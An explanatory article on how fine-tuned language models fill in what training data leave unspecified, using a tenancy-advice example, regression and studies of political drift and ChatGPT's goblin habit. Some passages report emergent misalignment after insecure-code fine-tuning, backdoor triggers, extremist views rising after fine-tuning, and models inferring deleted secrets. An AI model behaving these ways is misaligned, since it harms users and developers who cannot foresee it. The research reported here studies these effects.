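# How language models fill in what their training data leave unspecified

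## What training data can leave open

Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A developer who wants one for a particular job usually takes a trained model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Those examples cover only some situations. When people later use the model in other situations, several rules of behaviour may fit all the training examples but lead to different responses. The model then follows one of those rules, though nobody chose it. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

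Suppose an English housing charity fine-tunes a language model on several thousand questions from its website, each with an adviser's answer. Every question contains some sign that the writer rents in England, such as an amount in pounds or the name of a town. The advisers always apply English law but never say so, because everyone involved takes it for granted. The charity then puts the model online as a tenancy-advice assistant, and a tenant in Ontario asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit for damage. An English landlord may take a damage deposit but must protect it in an approved scheme, whereas an Ontario landlord may not take one and may only collect the last month's rent in advance.

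At least three rules fit every example in the charity's data:

- Always apply English law.
- Apply the law of the place the user states, and English law when the user states none.
- Apply the law of the user's place, as far as anything in the conversation shows it, and ask when it is unknown.

The rule that asks fits only because every question gives its writer's location away. If some questions had carried no clue and the advisers had answered them anyway, those examples would count against it. The rules part company as soon as the questions change:

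| The user's message | Always English law | Stated place, otherwise English law | User's place, otherwise ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a flat in Manchester | English law | English law | English law |
| States that the flat is in Ontario | English law | Ontario law | Ontario law |
| Names no place but mentions a hearing at the Landlord and Tenant Board, Ontario's tribunal | English law | English law | Ontario law |
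| Gives no clue | English law | English law | Asks |

The training set consists entirely of messages like the one about Manchester.

The training context is the set of situations, prompts and settings that the examples come from, here the charity's English website. A new context is any situation of use that differs from it in some attribute, such as the Ontario tenant's. The intended variable is the feature that the developer wants the behaviour to depend on. A careful developer of this assistant would want it to apply the law of the place where the user rents. That place is also an unspecified dimension of the data, meaning an attribute that never varies in the data or varies only in step with another, so the examples cannot show how behaviour should depend on it.

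Attributes that vary together are easy to overlook. Suppose the charity adds a thousand Ontario questions from a partner organisation whose web form opens every message with the same boilerplate line. The data now cover more than one place, but the boilerplate appears in all the Ontario questions and no others. An assistant that applies Ontario law whenever it sees the boilerplate fits the enlarged set as well as one that goes by the place, but it won't apply Ontario law when an Ontario tenant writes in without using the partner's form.

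Place is only one of many constants in the charity's set. All the questions date from the same few years, nearly all come from tenants, and all are in English. Most of these constants will never matter to anyone. Compatible rules are rules that agree on the training data but disagree in some new context, and a long list of constants means there are a great many of them.

### The set of equally good models

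*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the problem. Its unit of analysis is the pipeline, the whole procedure a developer uses to train and validate a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples set aside from training but drawn from the same source.

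To make this exact, let F be the set of predictors that the chosen architecture can express, and let D be the distribution from which both the training examples and the held-out examples come. The risk R(f) of a predictor f is its average error over D. For some small tolerance ε,

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest risk that any member of F attains. F* therefore holds all the predictors of near-equal risk, and the pipeline returns one of them. D'Amour and colleagues describe that one as arbitrarily chosen. They compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions are exact and the equations give no ground for preferring any of them.

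A large F* does harm only when its members disagree in a context where people use the model. Two networks can differ in millions of weights and still give the same answer to every question they will ever be asked. When members do disagree in such a context, testing on held-out examples won't reveal it, because those examples also come from D. If the charity sets aside a fifth of its questions for testing, an assistant that always applies English law will score the same as one that applies the law of the user's location.

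Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. Another ten thousand questions from English tenants would improve the assistant's knowledge of English law but would leave all three rules in F*. Underspecification therefore differs from having too few examples.

### A regression with one constant coordinate

Linear regression already shows the whole mechanism. Suppose the model is

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c,

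and the training data are three points at which x₁ is 0, 1 and 2 and y is 5, 7 and 9. In all three, x₂ equals 1. The slope in x₁ has to be 2. With x₂ stuck at 1, b and c enter every prediction only as the sum b + c, and the data fix that sum at 5. They fix nothing about how to divide it.

Training still divides the 5 between b and c. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from some initial values and repeatedly moves each coefficient a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The derivative of the squared error with respect to b is the derivative with respect to c multiplied by x₂, and since x₂ is always 1, the two are identical. If b and c both start at zero and the step sizes are equal, every step changes them by the same amount, and they finish at 2.5 each. This is the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (12.5 for b and c together,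 against 25 when one is 5 and the other is 0). In their analysis of a simple model, D'Amour and colleagues also use the fact that gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm fit.

When x₂ is 0, the term in b vanishes, and the prediction is the slope term plus c. The trained model adds 2.5 to the slope term. Two other fits match the data just as exactly, but the one with b = 5 and c = 0 adds 0, and the one with b = 0 and c = 5 adds 5.

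Seemingly routine changes to the training setup alter the result. Starting from b = 4 and c = 0 gives b = 4.5 and c = 0.5, because training preserves the initial difference between the two. Starting from zero with a step size for b four times that for c gives b = 4 and c = 1. With the constant attribute coded as 10 instead of 1, training from zero with equal steps would leave c at about 0.05, and the prediction would nearly vanish at x₂ = 0. All of these models fit the three points perfectly but behave differently at x₂ = 0, which nobody has in mind when choosing a step size or a coding scheme.

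In the tenancy assistant example, x₂ = 1 means that the user rents in England, c stands for behaviour that appears wherever the user is, and b stands for behaviour tied to England. A model with c = 5 corresponds to always applying English law. A model with b = 5 drops English law outside England, but nothing in the regression supplies Ontario law in its place. The analogy is limited because a language model can fall between these two rules in many more ways than a sum of two numbers can, for instance by giving Ontario's rules on deposits and England's on notice. A language model also doesn't start fine-tuning from zero, since it keeps what it learned in pretraining, its earlier training on general text.

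### Hyperpolation

Predicting the value at x₂ = 0 is an example of hyperpolation, a term the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) for estimating a function at points outside the subspace in which all the data lie. This differs from both interpolation and extrapolation in the usual sense.

His definitions rest on weighted sums of the data points, with weights that add up to 1. If every weight lies between 0 and 1, the sums fill the convex hull of the data, and a prediction inside it is interpolation. If the weights may also be negative or greater than 1, the sums fill the affine hull, which is the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data span. A prediction inside the affine hull but outside the convex hull is extrapolation, and a prediction outside the affine hull is hyperpolation. In the regression above, the data lie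 on the line x₂ = 1, with x₁ running from 0 to 2. On that line, a prediction at x₁ = 1.5 is interpolation and a prediction at x₁ = 10 is extrapolation. Any prediction at x₂ = 0 is hyperpolation, whatever the value of x₁.

Ord concedes that the problem is not well posed, since infinitely many functions pass through the data and differ elsewhere. He notes that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation, and that people manage both by preferring smooth or simple functions. Hyperpolation always allows one simple function, f(x, y) = f(x), which extends the known curve unchanged into the new dimension. The assistant that always applies English law does this, with the user's location as the new dimension.

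For some curves, there is a better guess than plain extrusion. Ord's main example is f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)), a wavy line with an unexplained 400 in it. Replacing the 400 with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple whose slice at y = −20 is the original curve. The surface is simpler than the curve because it has no unexplained constant. Similarly, the hyperbola √(x² + 1) is a slice through a cone. Ord thinks it possible that only cases like these, where the whole is simpler than the part, have a most likely answer other than plain extrusion.

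The tenancy rules have a somewhat similar structure. "Apply English law" contains an unexplained constant, England. Replacing it with a variable gives "apply the law of the place where the user rents", which is arguably a more natural rule. But other variables are possible, because English law is also the law of the place where the charity has its office and, in most of the examples, of the place where the user holds citizenship. Ord's formula has the same problem. Replacing the 400 with y instead of y² also yields a short formula that fits the whole curve, and he prefers y² because it produces the familiar expression for distance.

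The main objection to *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* came from a reader in its LessWrong discussion, who noted that the worked examples are all slices of some simpler object, whereas interpolation works for any set of points. The reader asked whether any nontrivial method of hyperpolation exists in general. The answer given there was that extrusion is general but boring, and that every other method depends on the constraints placed on the function.

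A version of this objection is harder to answer. Someone studying the ripple knows that there is one extra dimension and that it is spatial, like x, so it is sensible to look for a circular pattern. A set of tenancy questions is constant in indefinitely many respects, and nothing in it identifies the user's country as the dimension to generalise into, rather than the year or the user's age. Country is also not interchangeable with anything that does vary in the data, such as the size of a deposit.

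This seems right, and it rules out a general recipe. It is a weaker objection to the concept, because Ord never claims that the data are enough. He says that his example, predicting how a photographed scene will develop over the next few seconds, relies on detailed prior knowledge of how things move. Forecasting what a language model will do along a dimension that doesn't vary in its training data likewise requires knowing what tendencies the model had before it learned from those data.

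### Two senses of "arbitrary"

The resulting rule can be arbitrary in two senses. It can vary from one training run to the next, or it can be the same in every run but determined by something other than evidence about the right rule. Both can happen in the regression. If each run draws its starting values for b and c at random, the contribution at x₂ = 0 differs from run to run. If each run starts from zero, the contribution is always 2.5, but that value depends on the starting point and the step sizes, not on what is true at x₂ = 0.

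Both patterns appear in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit all the question examples in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give the same question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Questions formed from sentences of this second kind appeared only in the final test, where a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the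 linear rule.

The researchers repeated each training run with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance elements, such as its initial weights. Every model reached 100% on held-out questions of the training kind. Results on the final test depended on a side task in which the models copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. When the two kinds were mixed, the results varied by seed. With one statement in ten lacking the clause, the runs that settled clustered near 100% or near 0%, while others kept swinging between the two rules during training.

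With all 50 seeds, the copied statements decided which rule the model learned, although no copied statement shows how to form a question. Those statements were part of the training set, so the rule was not fixed entirely by something outside the data. Qin and colleagues caution that results from such synthetic settings may not carry over to larger models.

Run-to-run variation occurs in at least one large commercial model. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports fine-tuning runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that differed only in their random seed. The test was whether the model could identify US presidents from backdoor triggers (cues in the prompt that set off a trained behaviour) when both those presidents and those triggers had been left out of the training data. Some runs climbed from chance level to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, while others stayed near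 chance to the end. Both groups had similar, smooth training curves, so a developer watching only those curves could not have told the groups apart.

A developer can discover run-to-run variation by training a model several times and comparing the results in a new context. But repeated training won't reveal that the data left a rule open if every run learns the same rule, and agreement among ten runs may reassure people who ought to worry. If the charity fine-tunes its assistant ten times from the same pretrained model, on data that don't cover Ontario, and gets English law for the Ontario tenant each time, it has learned only that the outcome is reproducible.

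### Failures with other causes

A model might give the Ontario tenant a wrong answer because its training data left the rule unspecified, or because it does not know Ontario law, in which case every rule compatible with the data leads to a bad answer. Instructing the model to answer under Ontario law helps distinguish the two causes. If it then answers correctly, it had the knowledge but its default rule did not use it. A wrong answer suggests that it lacks the knowledge, but this evidence is weaker because fine-tuning might also have taught the model to disregard such instructions.

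Sometimes the prompt itself has two meanings. A tenant who writes only that she rents in London could mean London, England or London, Ontario, where different laws apply. No amount of training data can supply the missing detail, so the best a model can do is ask or answer for both places. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to infer a task from worked examples. In the ambiguous version, [2, 5] led to 2 and [4, 3] led to 4, which fits both "take the first number" and "take the even number". On new lists, the model's accuracy at picking the even number was 0%. With examples that excluded the other reading, such as [3, 4] leading to 4, its accuracy was 94%, so the failure on the ambiguous prompt was not due to a lack of ability.

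A prompt can be underspecified in the same way as training data, when two rules both fit its handful of examples. But whoever writes the prompt can resolve the ambiguity immediately by editing the prompt, without changing the model.

Underspecification is most often confused with the case in which the data favor the wrong rule. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list poorly curated data and prediction problems that do not match the application among the well-known reasons for failure. Their longer paper with colleagues calls such failures structural and gives the example of a medical-image classifier that relies on ink markings. If the ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier that uses it also does better on held-out data than one that ignores it. The rule the developer wanted then has a higher risk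 than the rule the classifier learned, and if the gap exceeds ε, the developer's rule is not in F*.

The tenancy assistant would fail in this way if the charity's archive did contain questions from Ontario, but hurried advisers had answered them under English law. Always applying English law would then fit the archive better than applying the law where the user lives. A model that learned perfectly from the archive would get the Ontario tenant's case wrong, and the charity would have to correct its existing answers before adding new ones.

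## Cases where a model filled in a place, a date or a character

### A city known only by its distances

A language model can sometimes work out an unstated place from its training examples and then use it to answer quite different kinds of questions. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions about the cities' locations. In one example, the question was how far City 50337 is from Santiago, and the answer was 11,800 kilometres. Other questions were about compass directions. No example linked a code name to a city's real name.

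Each coded city had 5,045 examples. The known cities in these examples were all at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so the model could not identify it from a nearby city. The researchers also shifted every distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, which kept the model from matching it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

At least two rules fit these examples. A model could treat City 50337 as a location with distances and directions but no other properties, or as another name for Paris. The two rules give different answers only to questions about something other than distance or direction, such as the local food. The system prompt, an instruction that came before every question, favoured the second rule because it described the model as an assistant at a GPS company with access to a database of the codes and the cities' real names.

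When asked which city a code stood for, ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about food, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

A model might say "Paris" about any unknown city because Paris is famous. For questions without answer options, Treutlein and colleagues therefore checked how often the same answer came up when they asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently did better than these baselines. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and instead put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

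These figures look better because of the cities chosen. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities, and they chose famous ones to get around it. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Istanbul and Ankara are about 350 km apart, and the models' average error on distances to new, faraway cities was 283 km, so their estimate of the position was probably too rough to overcome the bias towards Istanbul.

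A code name also hints that there is something to identify. *Connecting the Dots* included another task without this hint. The training examples were lists of numbers transformed by one of two functions, such as subtracting 1 or tripling, with no names for the functions and no indication that there were two. The models later beat the baseline at picking out the right pair, but still did poorly.

This early result came from models that are now several generations old, and Treutlein and colleagues thought at the time that the ability was too unreliable to matter for safety. Later experiments used data that looked less like a puzzle. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, cite an experiment in which training on an outdated classification of birds was enough to shift the identity a model took on. In their own experiments, training on 200 answers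 about economics changed a model's politics.

### Dates and places as cues for a pronoun

The distances contained evidence about the hidden city, but a model can also fill a gap when its input contains no evidence. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) had models supply the missing pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." Nothing in the sentence, including the year, indicates the teenager's gender. Yet in many of the models, the probabilities of "he" and "she" shifted with the year, and they shifted in a similar way when the sentence named a country.

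McMilin explains this with causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables influence which others. The person's gender influences the pronoun, and the date or place influences the text because the text mentions it. In a sentence about "the female engineer", gender also influences the text, and the text determines the pronoun. Neither is true of the sentence about 1953, so its text and pronoun should be unrelated.

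A fifth variable, S, stands for whether a text gets into the training data. Both W and G may influence S. On Wikipedia, for example, access to the resources that lead to coverage has plausibly come to depend less on gender over time, and not equally in all places. A model learns only from texts that got in. Among those, date and gender can be correlated even if they are independent in the world, and this opens a path from text to pronoun:

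X ← W → S ← G → Y.

McMilin illustrates the effect with a small simulation. G and W are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 5. A record enters the dataset only if G + W, plus a little noise, exceeds 20, which keeps about one record in twenty. A record with W = 4 then needs a G of about 16 to get in, but a record with W = 12 needs only about 8. Inside the dataset, high values of W therefore tend to go with lower values of G. The text and the pronoun follow

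X = W + γG + noise,
Y = γX + G + noise.

When γ = 1, the text contains information about gender, and the selection hardly changes the relation between X and Y. When γ = 0, X is only W plus noise and Y is only G plus noise, so any correlation between them in the dataset comes from the selection.

The models ranged from BERT, a small model from 2018, to GPT-3.5. Even a 1,000-fold difference in size had little effect on the strength of the correlations. Training after pretraining, especially on human ratings of the model's answers, seemed to matter most. The correlations were weakest in BART and the UL2 family. McMilin suggests that their more varied pretraining tasks may be the reason, but notes that these models differ from the rest in several other ways.

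The causal account remains a hypothesis, because McMilin could not inspect most of the models' training data or measure S inside them. It also predicts that a date should affect the pronoun only when the sentence doesn't specify the gender. McMilin tested this on 480 sentences about 60 occupations. One was "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", where the pronoun must refer to the man. Switching from the earliest to the latest date changed the pronoun's probability by at most 0.3 percentage points in the six models for which the paper lists this sentence. When "the patient" replaced "the man", the change was 6 to 27 points.

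McMilin used this difference to detect open sentences, classing a sentence as open when the change exceeded half a percentage point. The best two models, RoBERTa-large and a version of GPT-3.5, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on open and settled sentences) of about 84%, where chance is 50%. Several others did much worse, with GPT-3 at 60%.

A model's choice of pronouns should not depend on the year when the year is irrelevant. McMilin argues, citing a proof about selection bias, that rebalancing the data would not reliably remove this dependence. If two variables are connected only through how the data were selected, a developer cannot recover their unbiased relation from the selected data alone and needs outside data or further assumptions.

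### Weather in months and years outside the data

When a model writes about a date later than its training data, it may have to fill in how a trend continues. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to write BBC weather reports for London in 2050. Its training data include reports from 2023 and scientific papers predicting that the climate will warm. The model could reproduce the temperatures of 2023 or raise them in line with the papers. This example is only an illustration, and Meinke and Evans ran their tests on simpler tasks.

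In one weather task, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on short reports for the months from January to October. Rain became steadily more likely through the year, on a line that would run from 20% in January to 80% in December. The reports did not show whether the chance of rain should keep rising after October or fall back toward January's level. The model gave November and December rates between October's and January's. It did the same in every run, including those in which rain became less likely through the year. In effect, it treated the months as a cycle, which fits the calendar, although the data were generated from a straight line.

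Meinke and Evans then added plain statements about the missing months in 200 wordings, such as "Almost all days in November were sunny." The statements described one missing month as sunny and the other as rainy. They moved the forecasts in the right direction, but only by about as much as a change from 20% to 26%. If the model had treated the statements as true, its forecasts would have been close to 0% or 100%.

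A version with years came closer to the London example. The reports alternated between mostly sunny and mostly rainy years. The models continued this pattern into years outside the training range, but behaved erratically around 2020. Meinke and Evans suspect this was because those years lay near the end of the models' pretraining data. Statements about particular years had no detectable effect here, though the test had only four runs.

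In another task, the models learned from profiles of teachers in which 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. They extended each continent's ratio to countries missing from the profiles. When the data also included statements that almost all teachers in one of the missing countries were women, the models' odds for that country shifted toward women, but again modestly. The effect was only slightly larger in the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) than in the smallest (0.4 billion).

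These results suggest that a model asked about London's weather in 2050 would mostly repeat the weather of 2023. But the models tested are old, and the tests measured only immediate answers. A current model that reasons in writing before it answers could recall the warming forecasts and apply them.

### Character and political outlook

Training examples can also leave open what kind of person would have written them. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour. As Graham and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in tasks unrelated to programming. Other researchers have reproduced the effect in several families of models and with other data, including bad medical advice. Insecure code is equally consistent with an assistant that has generally harmful aims and an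 otherwise decent assistant that writes bad code.

Graham and colleagues asked whether data with no obvious flaws could have a similar effect. They wrote 200 questions on economics and three sets of answers, one leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and passed an automated check for harmful content. The researchers also filtered out anything off topic. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked each copy about other subjects. A second language model rated the political lean of the replies.

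The model trained on right-leaning answers moved to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the model trained on left-leaning answers moved to the left. Answers shifted even on holiday plans and food. Replies to control questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The researchers repeated the test with multiple-choice questions, which need no rater, and found the same pattern.

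The shifts became weaker when the researchers rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, so style mattered as well as content. Training on the balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so material that looks neutral to its author may still change a model's outlook.

The idea that the model inferred a conservative author and took on his views explains the direction of the shifts but not all the results. Graham and colleagues also scored how extreme the models' replies were, from 0 to 1. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28, against 0.09 for the original GPT-4.1. On prompts that probed for hard-left views, it scored 0.31, against 0.11. A change of political character alone should not have produced the second increase. The fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's general reluctance to endorse extreme positions,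 particularly as many of these prompts pushed towards them. On eight open questions about social groups, which did not push towards extreme positions, 28% of the right-leaning model's replies still contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how far such shifts spread. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then gave them direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that could reveal gender bias. The shift was smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but it still affected the practical task.

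For comparison, the same study trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions but had no effect on more distant questions or practical tasks. Plain statements also had only a small effect in the weather experiments. In both studies, examples of how to respond influenced the models more widely than statements of fact did.

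The direction of a shift is not always easy to guess from the data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from America's coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but they usually gave similar answers to each other, with no clear lean either way. Supporters of particular teams do differ in politics on average, but the models did not use this cue as Terry had predicted.

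A developer who wants an assistant for economics questions doesn't need it to adopt new opinions on criminal justice. Such a shift is also easy to miss, because the fine-tuned models in Graham and colleagues' study scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard test of school mathematics.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI found a habit spreading in this way in a product it had already released. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and an OpenAI researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit was even stronger in GPT-5.4.

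OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins to a setting that let users choose a personality for it. One of them, Nerdy, had a system prompt asking for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained this personality with reinforcement learning, which automatically scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score meant to encourage nerdiness also happened to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them.

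The score favoured mentions of goblins in Nerdy's conversations, so their appearance there was not a case of underspecification. But OpenAI applied the score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left unspecified whether the model should use creature metaphors only as Nerdy or under any prompt.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But the habit was also growing without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI compared samples with and without the prompt over the course of training, and goblins became more common in both by nearly the same proportion, though they were much rarer without it.

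Fine-tuning data was another cause, besides spread between contexts. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on those examples would be copying its data, with or without Nerdy. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the later growth came from this source.

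OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention "goblins, gremlins, and other creatures", as Mother Jones reported in *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

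Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, induced a similar habit in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned separate copies on answers containing the word "goblin", each with a different system prompt, and then counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts. How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. It spread widely when that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some others it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

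### Which of these inferences were wanted

In these cases, the models sometimes correctly inferred a hidden fact, sometimes supplied a harmless default, and sometimes supplied a detail that was wrong in the new context.

| What the data left open | What the model supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a code stood for, when it was Paris | Paris, more often than not | Correct inference |
| Which city a code stood for, when it was Ankara | Istanbul | Error |
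| The weather in November and December | Rates between October's and January's | Harmless default |
| Whether a person in a dated sentence is "he" or "she" | Odds that depend on the year | Error |
| What the writer of right-leaning economics answers thinks about other subjects | Right-leaning views on most of them | Error for a developer who wanted only an economics assistant |
| Whether creature metaphors belong to the Nerdy personality alone | Some goblins under other prompts too | Harmless in small doses, an error where they are out of place |

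The same process inside a model can produce both correct inferences and errors. For example, a preference for famous cities helps the model identify a hidden city if it is Paris, but makes an error more likely if it is Ankara. Every hidden city in the main experiment of Treutlein and colleagues was famous, so we can't tell from that experiment how much of the model's success depends on this preference. Testing the tenancy-advice assistant only on questions from England has the same weakness.

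An inference can also be correct but unwanted. Treutlein and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they chose their task. A developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough indirect evidence for the model to work it out. If the GPS company had introduced its codes to keep the cities secret, a model that identified City 50337 as Paris would have revealed one of them.

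## Why a model settles on one of the rules that fit

When several rules fit the training examples, the examples alone cannot explain why a model follows one rather than another. Whatever else leads the model to that rule is called its inductive bias, and researchers have traced it to several sources. Some of their proposals concern the arithmetic of training and others concern the kind of rule training tends to produce, so more than one can be true of the same model.

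### The weights at the start

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. The constant-coordinate regression imitated this in the run that started at b = 4 and c = 0, as if earlier training had already tied most of the effect to x₂. That run ended at b = 4.5 and c = 0.5, so it predicts 0.5 at the untested point x₁ = x₂ = 0, while the run that started from zero predicts 2.5. With the same data and procedure, a run that started at b = 0 and c = 4 would predict 4.5.

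In each case, training ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues rely on this property in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. In the linear models they analyze, gradient descent from pretrained weights finds the smallest change that fits the new examples. A pretrained model that tends to apply the law of whatever place a user mentions would already answer the charity's Manchester questions under English law. Fine-tuning would have little to correct, so the tendency would have a good chance of surviving.

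Language models show a similar dependence on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models read synthetic documents about how they were meant to behave. In a toy example, one model's documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another's explained them by pro-American values. Both models then had identical fine-tuning on chats that expressed the cheese preferences, and each adopted the broader value from its own documents.

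The earlier documents gave these models an explicit reason for the preferences they were about to learn, a stronger hint than ordinary pretraining usually provides. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found the method less dependable. Its training documents described a charter for models and included many demonstrations of models following it, but the models generalised inconsistently to clauses left out of the later fine-tuning. They generalised even less well when the researchers replaced the demonstrations of those clauses with descriptions of the same total length, so some of the benefit came from earlier data that showed the desired behaviour directly.

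A model's state before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will behave afterward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on narrow data such as risky financial advice, then scored their answers to more than 1,700 other questions for harmlessness. A simple statistical model could predict 20–50% of the variation in these scores from the activations (internal signals) that each question had produced in the Qwen model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data also mattered, since the same model showed different patterns of scores after training on different narrow datasets.

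### Inferring a hidden fact

A model might also treat its training examples as evidence about the situation it is in. In an idealised version of the tenancy case, the questions carry no clue to where their writers live, and a Bayesian reasoner considers whether all of the users are in England. Suppose the prior odds are 1:99. Suppose also that an answer which applies English law without asking is nine times likelier if all users are in England than if they are not. Each such answer multiplies the odds by nine:

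| Answers seen | Odds that all users are in England |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 |
| 1 | 9:99 |
| 2 | 81:99 |
| 3 | 729:99, about 7 to 1 |

Three answers are enough to raise a remote possibility to a probability of 88%, but this calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If the charity has a rule against asking questions back, all three answers follow from that rule, and together they provide little more evidence than a single answer.

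This reasoner would still apply Ontario law to the Ontario tenant's question. A message from Ontario is almost impossible if every user is in England, so the reasoner would abandon that conclusion after reading one. It would assume English law only for users who gave no clue about where they were. A model that always applies English law must be doing something other than this inference or not using the evidence in the message.

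Gradient training need not follow the Bayesian calculation. Each step makes the training answers more probable, and strengthening a habit of citing English law does this just as well as forming a belief about where the users live. A Bayesian counts each answer once, whereas fine-tuning often goes through the same answers several times, and the learning rate (the size of the steps) affects how far the model moves. Training may also use only part of the evidence. In the charity's real archive, the questions reveal that the users are in England, but developers often train a model only to predict the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. The questions then influence the weights only through the answers that follow them.

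Experiments also show a gap between fitting examples and inferring the fact or task behind them. Treutlein and colleagues noted that the models in their experiment with coded cities predicted the training examples significantly more reliably than they stated the hidden fact. A reasoner that predicted the distances by first concluding that City 50337 was Paris would do both equally well. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner on ambiguous tasks. The largest models trained with human feedback matched or outperformed human participants, but all the models fell short of the ideal. The models had to infer the tasks from their prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

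### Linking what occurs together

A cruder process could explain some of the same successes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that language models link concepts that occur together in training, whether or not one causes the other. This tendency makes a model appear to generalise well when the link holds in the world, and hallucinate, or confidently state a falsehood, when it doesn't.

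To test this, the researchers invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and a second attribute, such as speaking French. The fine-tuning data included the fact for all 20 people but the second attribute for only four, and the researchers tested whether the model would supply it for the other 16. In other versions, the second attribute contradicted general knowledge (people in Paris spoke Mandarin) or was unrelated to the fact (people born in Brazil programmed in Assembly).

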